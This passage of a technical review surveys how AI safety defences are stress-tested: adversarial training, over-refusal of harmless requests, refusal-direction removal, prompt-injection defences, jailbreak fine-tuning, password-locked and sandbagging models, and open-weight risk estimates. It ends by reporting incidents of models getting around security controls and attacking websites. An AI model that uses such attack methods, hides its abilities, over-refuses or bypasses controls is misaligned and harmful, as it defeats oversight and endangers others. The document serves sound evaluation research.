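*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that targeted LAT protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct much better against GCG than against CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code. The average harmfulness score fell from 29.8 to 4.5 out of 100 under GCG, but only from 22.3 to 19.2 under CodeChameleon. The researchers think this is because training attacks that aim for fixed harmful replies keep exposing the model to much the same kind of failure, while real jailbreaks vary widely.

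Their alternative trains many offsets at an early layer without a target reply, and measures the average shift each causes at a later layer. These shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is higher when the shifts are large and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of lengths 3 and 4 give a norm of 7 if they are at right angles, but 5 if they point the same way.

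Training against these offsets cut CodeChameleon's score to 8.3. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on the 64 most varied offsets protected the model as well as training on all 512, so variety seems to matter more than the number of attacks.

### Refusing harmless requests

Training against an activation attack that is too strong can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses when a certain activation is above 0. Harmful requests put it at 2 and harmless ones between −3 and −1. An attack that can move the activation by 1 leaves a harmful request at 1, so the model still refuses. An attack that can move it by 4 takes the request to −2, where some harmless requests also lie. If the model learns to refuse there, it will refuse those too. If no prompt can move a harmful request by more than 1, this training makes the model less useful without making it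 safer against prompts. In a real model, other activations may still differ between harmful and harmless requests, so the model may be able to refuse the attacked requests while refusing fewer harmless ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training Gemma against larger embedding attacks made it more robust but less useful. Sheshadri and colleagues saw almost no loss of usefulness on Llama 3, which still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of their harmful ones. But Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the same method, targeted LAT, raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 10% to 38% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Chen and Wang's own method raised it to 20%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, targeted LAT raised the rate only from 1.2% to 4.7%.

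A defence can look strong because the model refuses more, so robustness figures mean little without a measure of how often the model answers harmless requests. *MixAT* (2025) reports both for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first column counts a request as broken if the model gave a harmful answer to the plain request or under any of six attacks. The second gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

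| Training | Broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Targeted LAT, released model | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Targeted LAT, retrained | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Persuasive paraphrases only | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases and GCG, with embedding attacks | 15.0% | 47.6% |

The retrained LAT model and the one trained only on paraphrases answered the same share of harmless requests, and their robustness differed by one request out of 40. Training against latent attacks therefore had no clear advantage over training on paraphrases. The researchers used the public LAT code but could not reproduce the released model's robustness, which suggests the method is hard to tune.

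CAT and the combined method in the last row also answered similar shares of harmless requests, but the combined method was far more robust. It starts its embedding attacks from requests that are already jailbreaks, which are more dangerous starting points. Including GCG suffixes increased the training time from under two hours to almost 13.

Training on text can cause over-refusal too. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please". It also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. The model had apparently learned to refuse the blunt style of the training requests.

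### Attacks chosen with the defence in mind

An attacker who knows how a model was trained can look for what the training left out. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-chat with untargeted latent adversarial training at layer 4, then attacked it by removing a refusal direction computed from the trained model's own activations. After the attack, the model refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original model and 38% for one trained on embedding attacks.

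The gap between 17% and 20% could be chance, but LAT clearly did not help. Abbas and colleagues found that LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which may make refusal easier to remove. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless activations, up from 54%. Training a model to resist one kind of activation attack therefore does not guarantee that it will resist another, let alone every prompt attack.

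Attackers limited to text can adapt as well. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take over an AI agent. The best earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains on a fixed set of simple injected texts, and the strongest adaptive attacks have reached success rates above 95% against it.

Training on strong text attacks worked much better. For each training example, the researchers used PAIR to search for the most effective of 240 injections, and trained Qwen3.6-27B on the results with a new loss function. They then gave an adaptive attacker up to 800 attempts at each task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and the model did about as well as before on ordinary work. The new loss accounts for part of the improvement, but the stronger training attacks alone cut success rates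 by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks.

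## Whether an attack reveals a capability or adds it

If a tester fine-tunes a model on biology texts and the model then answers biology questions correctly, it may already have had the knowledge, or the fine-tuning may have supplied it. If the fine-tuning supplied it, the result is a false positive, which can occur even without unreachable internal states.

A prompt can supply the answer too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as having a capability only if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself provide the capability, brings it out. For translating French words, a prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French-English dictionary. A tester who reads the prompt will notice a dictionary, but nobody can read the 81,920 numbers of a 20-vector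 soft prompt that way, let alone a change to billions of weights.

### How much an attack can carry

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate word for word. The attack adds an offset of any size to the embeddings of the first few tokens and adjusts it for up to 300 steps, until the model continues with a chosen sequence of random tokens. Fort describes this as an attack on activations, but in the detailed experiments it is an embedding perturbation. The longest sequence that the attack can force, at a success rate of 50%, follows the rule

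t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of positions the attacker alters, f is the fraction of the numbers at each position that they may change, and n is the number of prompts the same offset has to work for, each with a different target sequence. The constant κ depends on the model and is about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 2,048 numbers per position. An attacker who controls one position can therefore dictate about 128 tokens, or one token for every 16 numbers. If they may change only half the numbers and the offset has to work for four prompts, they can dictate 128 × 0.5 × 1 / 4 = 16 tokens per prompt.

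A universal attack can thus carry less information per question, but the total across all questions stays the same. Fort tested up to eight positions and eight prompts. If the rule also held for 20 positions and many more prompts, the attack could control about 2,570 tokens, or 40,000 bits, which would be more than enough to encode the answers to 1,300 four-choice questions (2,600 bits).

Hard prompts control much less of the output than altered activations do. In the smaller Pythia-70M, altering the activations at a single position forced 24 output tokens, while Fort needed about eight prompt tokens to force one. At that rate, a 20-token prompt could dictate two or three tokens. Fine-tuning gives an attacker far more numbers to adjust, since a rank-16 LoRA update to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 64 times as many as the activations at one position in Pythia-1.4B.

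But an attack with enough capacity to add answers also needs a source for them. Fort gave the optimiser its target sequence. An optimiser that trains on ten biology questions has only ten answers to learn from. If the model then answers a thousand others, most of the information probably came from somewhere other than the training data for the attack.

### Ruling out other explanations

Testers can test whether an attack reveals a capability or adds it by limiting how much information the attack carries, removing its access to answers, or running it on a model that never had the capability.

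| Control | What it rules out | What could still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| One universal attack for all questions | A separate push towards each correct letter | Stored answers to the training questions |
| Held-out questions | Stored answers | Patterns that both sets of questions share |
| Training text that lacks the answers | Facts copied from the text | Related facts, or practice with the test format |
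| Harmless text on other subjects | Anything the text teaches about the subject | A general improvement in answering questions |
| The same attack on a model without the capability | Gains that the attack produces by itself | Other differences between the two models |

Che and colleagues used the first control throughout, but it works best together with the second. Even held-out questions can mislead. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before these authors were invented, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although facts about one invented person should not help with another. The model had probably learned how the question writers tended to write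 correct answers.

The biology test WMDP-Bio has the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. It therefore uses two stricter versions of the test. One keeps 868 questions that at least one of three other models got wrong when shown only the answer choices. The other has 1,076 questions and uses a cloze format, in which the model scores each answer separately without seeing the alternatives.

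A tester can check whether a training text contains the answers by using it to train a model that lacks the knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) did this with three sets of text that had restored knowledge in unlearned models. The texts did not improve the ordinary models, so they had not supplied the answers. One of the three subjects was Harry Potter, and an ordinary Llama 2 already has a good deal of knowledge about it, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the other two.

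The size of the training set can also help show whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or added it. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. After fine-tuning on five text samples from outside the forgotten material, the model's score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five samples could hardly have taught it that much biology, so the fine-tuning probably revealed knowledge the model still had.

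Feng and colleagues are more suspicious of long hard prompts. Łucki's group also optimised a 100-token prefix that brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on the biology test. Such a prefix can encode about 1,500 bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the correct answers to 55% of some 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. Fewer bits would actually be enough, because a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest also scores 55%. The prefix therefore had room for the answers, but there was no obvious source for them, because the optimiser had used fewer than ten questions.

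To show that a prefix can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it had memorised the answers. They then optimised a prefix on this copy, using seven questions, and added it to the start of each question given to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of this gain may have come from better test-taking rather than stored answers. Running the same optimisation on the original model would help to separate these two effects.

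The tester should also have the model write out its answers, because a user who wants the information needs the text. In another of their experiments, the model scored 53.9% with an optimised prefix when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when they checked the text it generated.

### Capabilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can test these methods on models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong behaviour without the password, and compared the resulting scores with those the models got when given the password.

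For instance, they locked a version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter coding model so that it imitated Pythia-1B on programming problems. They also locked models on mathematics, on explaining mistakes in code, and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

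Fine-tuning also recovered skills that the training examples did not cover. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and in a model locked on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one largely unlocked the other. This usually worked even when each area had its own password. A few demonstrations could not have taught all these skills, so the model must already have had them.

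But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text therefore gives clear evidence only when the capability returns, and a tester who sees no improvement can't conclude that the capability is absent.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. Training on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, left performance well below what the model achieved with the password. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

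The choice between demonstrations and rewards doesn't determine whether training adds a capability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

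The password locks in these experiments may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues added them by fine-tuning models that were already trained, which often changes only surface behaviour. In a test with tiny transformers, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities because of their own goals or reasoning.

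*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock intended to be stronger, which also makes the model's internal activations differ when the password is missing. Its method starts from prefilling because prefilling partly recovers hidden capabilities without any training or demonstrations.

### Counting what fine-tuning adds

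Two models can start with the same score and end with the same score after fine-tuning, although one already knew the subject and the other had to learn it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two cases by how quickly each model improves. They measure the loss ℓᵢ on each training example just before the model trains on it, then compare the total with the loss L_test that the finished model has on new examples:

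EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

where n is the number of examples and EDL stands for excess description length. Measured in bits, it estimates how much useful information the model took from the training data.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 four-choice questions. Both start with a loss of 2 bits per question, the loss from guessing, and end at 0.2. The first reaches 0.2 after one example, so its total loss is 2 + 999 × 0.2 = 201.8 bits. Its EDL is 1.8 bits, which is that total minus the 200 bits it would have accumulated at a loss of 0.2 throughout. The second improves steadily, so its average loss is 1.1 bits and its EDL is 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits. The first probably only had to learn which of its abilities to use, while the second had to learn the subject.

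If the labels are random, the EDL is close to zero however long the training lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps with new questions. Learning an answer format adds bits, mostly at the start of training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, and a badly chosen learning rate could make a capability the model already has look as if training had added it.

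*Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models. When a capability is already present, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of the model's best performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the size of the weight change instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Ten parameters at 16 bits each hold 160 bits, enough for the answers to at most 80 four-choice questions. If such a small change raised a model's score across a test of 1,300 such questions, most of the answers would have to come from what was already in the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers set and report a similar limit, which they call an injection budget.

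### Soft prompts as a measure of distance

Testers who train a model for one capability can also optimise a soft prompt, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes. A soft prompt is easy to vary in size, and Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposed using that size to measure how far a behaviour lies from what a model does by default. The "conditional distance" is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss on a task below a chosen threshold:

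C = min { n : L(n) ≤ T }

where L(n) is the loss with n trained vectors and T is the threshold. If no threshold suggests itself, the tester can look for the point at which further vectors stop helping. The table shows losses for Pythia models with 410 million parameters, except for chess, where the model had 160 million.

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token text | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
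| Find a path across a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict text like its training data | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

One vector was nearly enough to make the model repeat a token, so repetition is very close to its default behaviour. The last row checks for hidden ability. If the model could predict text better than it normally does, a soft prompt might reveal this, but none of the sizes tested improved its predictions.

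The loss on chess kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it was 0.91, but Nordby found that even with that many, the model struggled to produce legal moves. Those vectors contain 786,432 numbers and were trained on about 28 million tokens of chess games. By Fort's rule, they could control some 37,000 tokens in this model, so the soft prompt may have learned some of the patterns itself. A small distance is good evidence that a capability was already present, but a large one could mean either that the capability is hard to reach or that it is missing and the soft prompt has partly replaced it.

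Poor training can also make a distance look too large. On the grid task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, and most of Nordby's runs stopped before converging because compute was limited. Counting numbers instead of vectors would make comparisons between models fairer, because one vector holds 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 1,024 in the one with 410 million parameters.

### What it takes to teach missing knowledge

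Unlearned models recover so much of their knowledge that they are poor examples of ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* offers a better comparison because it kept hazardous biology out of the training data from the start. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of its two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the main training set. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data scored about 50% on the original biology test.

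The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Each attack took 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. The filtered models still resisted substantially, and lasted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid representation rerouting, which the paper calls circuit breaking.

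Researchers optimised universal offsets to the models' hidden activations on 32 questions and tested them on others. Scores on the multiple-choice version rose considerably, even though the models had not been trained on the subject, but the same kind of attack failed on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that the offsets taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, the higher scores are a false positive that using universal offsets and held-out questions did not prevent.

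An attempt to strengthen the filter supports the same conclusion. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology documents with false information and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the models had probably become better at guessing from the form of the questions.

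Missing knowledge is also easy to supply in a prompt. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in front of a question, filtered models could find the answer in it. By Greenblatt's definition, the model doesn't possess this knowledge, because the abstract supplies it, as the dictionary does.

These experiments suggest that a tester learns more from how much data and training a weight attack needs than from whether it succeeds. With enough of both, an attacker could presumably teach almost any model the missing biology, so success alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was already there. Five samples were enough for the unlearned model in Łucki's experiment, while the filtered models still resisted after tens of thousands of documents. The unlearned and filtered models differ in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

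For someone who has to build the dataset from scratch, the data may cost more than the computing. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of over $200,000 for creating the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that its attack data came from. Extra training steps are cheap by comparison, so a tester should report how much relevant text an attack needed as well as how many steps it ran.

The effort an attack requires is a better guide to whether it reveals or adds knowledge than to whether it reveals or adds a tendency. Earlier researchers found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to attack with prompts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model can produce toxic text or try to comply with a harmful request without knowing any precise facts. An attacker may therefore be able to add such a tendency with almost as little effort as it takes to bring out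 an existing one.

An attack can also need a lot of resources because the defence hinders training but leaves the knowledge in place, as TAR did. A tester should therefore try several learning rates and kinds of data, and judge the model by the successful attack that needs the fewest resources.

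## Which level fits which kind of deployment

The effort an attack takes matters only if the attacker can carry it out, which depends on how the developer releases the model. For each kind of release, a tester can run a direct test, which allows the same changes the attacker could make. A stronger attack gives a cautious estimate of the risk, because it may also find failures the attacker could never cause.

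### Services that accept only text

If users can only send text, the direct test is a search for hard prompts. A tester who has the weights should still use gradient methods such as GCG in that search, since outsiders can compute prompts on an open model and use them against a closed one.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why this works for text but usually not for soft prompts. Suppose a model turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second model may produce the same outputs from a rotated representation:

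φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, so w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x)

Any change to x then affects both models equally. But adding δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

For example, suppose φ(x) is (2, 1) and w is (1, 0), so the output is 2. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives a second model with representation (1, −2) and weights (0, −1), which also outputs 2. Adding (3, 0) to the representation raises the first model's output to 5 but leaves the second's at 2. If Q is a random rotation, the effect of the best attack on the first model averages zero on the second, and its typical size is 1/√H of the original effect, where H is the width. At a width of 4,096, that is 1/64, or 1.6%.

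Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained universal soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models and applied them to other models of the same width, where they almost never worked. The exception was a family of 13 models, a small Llama 3 model and versions fine-tuned from it, within which soft prompts transferred well, often with no loss of success. The activations of these models pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The soft-prompt attacks varied a lot from run to run, which weakens the evidence.

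Text attacks transferred much better, but unevenly. Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes on pairs of models that accept images and text, then tried them on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed on every test request for one model and on none for another, so one failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suffixes also seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. A company that fine-tunes an open model and offers it through a text box should assume that attackers have a close copy to practise on.

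Tampering attacks provide only a cautious estimate for a hosted service. A false negative in the text search is usually more serious than a false positive, although false positives can waste a lot of work if the possible harm is small. The company can at least respond to a failure that testers missed. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what.

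### Testing a closed model without its refusals

A developer can avoid much of the search for jailbreaks by testing a "helpful-only" version of its model, one that complies with harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used such a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, to approximate the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

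With a helpful-only version, the developer changes the weights instead of the attacker. Testing this version avoids the false negatives that refusals cause, but it doesn't give a strict upper bound on capability. A good prompt can help a model use what it knows, as it did for the original Llama model in Che and colleagues' experiments, so a helpful-only version tested with poor prompts could look less capable than it is.

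Another option is to leave the model as it is and switch off the system-level safeguards around it. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, government agencies did this to closed US models in 2026 when they compared them with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public versions of the closed models still have these safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, but not how much help a member of the public could get from each.

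Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to bring out a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. The code mentions fine-tuning as one way to do so. Testing with simple prompts would fall short of this standard if the likely attackers were skilled, even for a model that only accepts text.

### Images and prefilled replies

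Many services also accept images. In a common design, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model can process. The converted vectors take up positions in the input sequence, much like a soft prompt, but the attacker can choose only vectors that some image produces.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. These values are discrete, like tokens, but changing one by 1 has very little effect on the network, so an attacker can follow the gradient and round the result. Optimizing an image is therefore easier than optimizing a hard prompt but harder than optimizing a soft prompt, although neither the set of possible images nor the set of possible hard prompts contains the other.

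In 2023, Carlini and colleagues broke models that accept images and text by altering the images, while the text attacks of the time had little success. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Carlini's group suspected that a better text attack might also work, and GCG soon did. In this case, vulnerability to image attacks correctly predicted vulnerability to text attacks, but one case can't show how often that prediction holds.

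An attacker needs a model's gradients to compute an image attack on it directly, and using another model's gradients instead has mostly failed. Two research groups found in 2024 that images optimised on some models did not break others, even when optimised on eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the projectors, which differ between models. When they optimised the projector's output vectors instead of the image, the attack did transfer. They studied only models with a separate projector, so other designs may behave differently.

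A direct test of a closed service uses text and any images an outsider could find without the weights, including pictures of written instructions. Images computed with the model's own gradients give a cautious estimate of the risk. They become a direct test if the company built its service on an open model, because attackers can then compute the same images.

Some services also let users prefill the start of the model's reply. This is still a hard-prompt attack because the attacker supplies only tokens, but the attacker can write an affirmative opening directly instead of searching for a prompt that makes one probable.

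The weakness that Mishra and colleagues found by forcing replies to start with "Here" matters directly only where users can control how a reply starts. Trying a few openings on such a service takes almost no effort, so a tester has little excuse for leaving them out. If the service doesn't give users that control, a successful attack that uses a forced opening could be a false positive.

### Fine-tuning services

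Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples. This allows a restricted form of weight attack, because customers choose the training data but can't edit the weights by hand, for instance to remove a refusal direction, and the company can screen the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this situation from three others, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into someone else's training data, changes the weights directly, or publishes a tampered LoRA update for others to download.

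Murphy and colleagues tested how much the restriction helped by jailbreak-tuning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some of them behind services that screened the training data. One form of the attack reached nearly the maximum StrongREJECT score on every model. A fine-tuning job on the closed models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores, so the attack removed their refusals without making them much less capable.

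Google's service did not screen the data, so the researchers could also train models on harmful examples alone. This made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than their standard data did, but made Gemini 2.0 Flash only 10 to 20 points more harmful. A screen that stopped openly harmful data would have protected the older model much more than the newer one. The models tested date from 2023 to 2025, and companies may have improved their screening since.

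The direct test is to fine-tune the model through the service itself, with the screening on. Unrestricted fine-tuning inside the company gives a cautious estimate. Murphy and colleagues want companies to go further and show that a model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. This would make the cautious estimate the standard for release, which is easier to justify when the concern is weapons than when it is insults.

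The tester should also try fine-tuning on harmless data, since this can weaken safety training too. A company that runs the fine-tuning can correct for this during or after training. As Hossain and colleagues note, a developer that has released the weights no longer has that option.

### Open and stolen weights

Anyone who has the weights can make changes at every level and combine them. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models and found at least one attack on each that reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

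False positives mostly disappear in this setting, because an attacker with the same budget can repeat whatever the tester did. It also matters less whether an attack reveals a capability or adds it, since the attacker can do either. The tester instead has to decide how much money, skill and data a realistic attacker would have.

Wallace and colleagues stated these assumptions when they tested gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released its weights in 2025. They assumed an attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, knew how to run reinforcement learning and could collect specialised data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Developers of earlier open models had instead estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

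The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two fields. One training run used biology tasks with a web browser, and the other used 264 hacking exercises with a terminal.

The biology results show why refusals are a poor measure for open weights. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than o3 on three of the four biology tests, and worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

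The hacking run achieved little, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks. The fine-tuned model's remaining mistakes were mostly general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for high risk in both fields, and the comparison with o3 contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

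Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But their estimate of what an attacker could achieve with gpt-oss is only a lower bound on the worst case, because they had limited training data and simple tools and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training.

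A false negative is especially harmful here because a developer can't recall downloaded weights. The UK AI Security Institute describes the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

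The same tests apply to a closed model whose weights someone might steal. The developer can treat the results as less important if theft is unlikely, but a thief who can break into a leading laboratory may also have the money and skill to fine-tune the model well.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit what an attacker could get from its next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed hacking material from both the training texts and the reinforcement-learning exercises, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

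Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the previous model scored only 33%. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.5 points, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it as long as general coding ability keeps improving.

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November under a licence that lets others modify and fine-tune the model. Colville notes that the model refused none of the questions when the testing company Artificial Analysis measured its hacking ability. An attacker would therefore hardly need to remove refusals first.

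We don't yet know whether fine-tuning can restore the missing 9.5 points. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt. One obstacle is the model's size. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs more memory on top of that. Moonshot could run the test most easily because it has the unfiltered version to compare with.

The removal may be easier to undo than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which kept hazardous biology out from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and leaving material out of the later training does not erase what K3 had already learned. However, extra training on hacking improved gpt-oss only slightly, so a smaller attacker may struggle to match what Moonshot's own training would have added.

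Other Chinese companies have also become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private. Users of a hosted model can't fine-tune it unless the company offers that service. Without it, a fine-tuning attack would no longer directly test what users could do with Alibaba's flagship.

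### Partly protected weights

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between open and closed weights. Users could fine-tune most of the model, but the developer would protect a small component, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. The component sits after the last layer and is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged while stopping it from learning from harmful examples.

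It works in two steps. For an activation h, written as a row of numbers, the first step multiplies h by

s = hWhᵀ

and the second step undoes the multiplication. The developer collects harmful examples and chooses the matrix W so that hW is zero for them. Every term in the gradient of the first step contains hW, so for these examples the gradient is zero and the layers below learn nothing.

Suppose W keeps only the second number in h. For a harmless example with h = (1, 2), s is 4, so the first step gives (4, 8) and the second restores (1, 2). For a harmful example with h = (3, 0), the gradient is zero, but the first step also outputs zero, so the second step can't recover h.

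Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a W that makes hW small but almost never exactly zero on harmful examples, so the second step can restore h. By the chain rule, two steps that together leave h unchanged also leave the gradient unchanged, so an added gate has to block the gradient. The gate sets it to zero whenever ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is at or below a threshold.

In one test, harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B from 1% to 74%, while the protected model stayed at 1%. However, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples the developer had used to construct W. The gate blocked all of them, so the weights received no harmful updates and the result was almost guaranteed. On a harder dataset, a threshold strict enough to block every harmful reference example also blocked 21% of harmless examples for one model and 31% for another, which would hinder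 legitimate fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component, because they say this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They also consider only fine-tuning on example answers, with about 100 harmful examples and a single graphics processor. The component doesn't change the model's answers, so existing jailbreaks and prefilled openings should still work. Removing a refusal direction should also work, because it doesn't use the gradient that the gate blocks.

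A direct test would include these attacks, harmful examples unlike the developer's own, and a serious attempt to remove the gate. If people run the model on their own machines, the defence depends mainly on how hard the gate is to remove. Testing with unrestricted access to all the weights gives a cautious estimate, and it becomes the direct test once someone publishes a way to remove the gate.

### Failures without an attacker

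A model can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Ding and Anderson mention incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI got around security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. To estimate how often such failures happen, a tester would sample situations from the model's normal use. Even a hard-prompt attack gives only a cautious estimate of that rate, because ordinary users do not search for the worst possible text.

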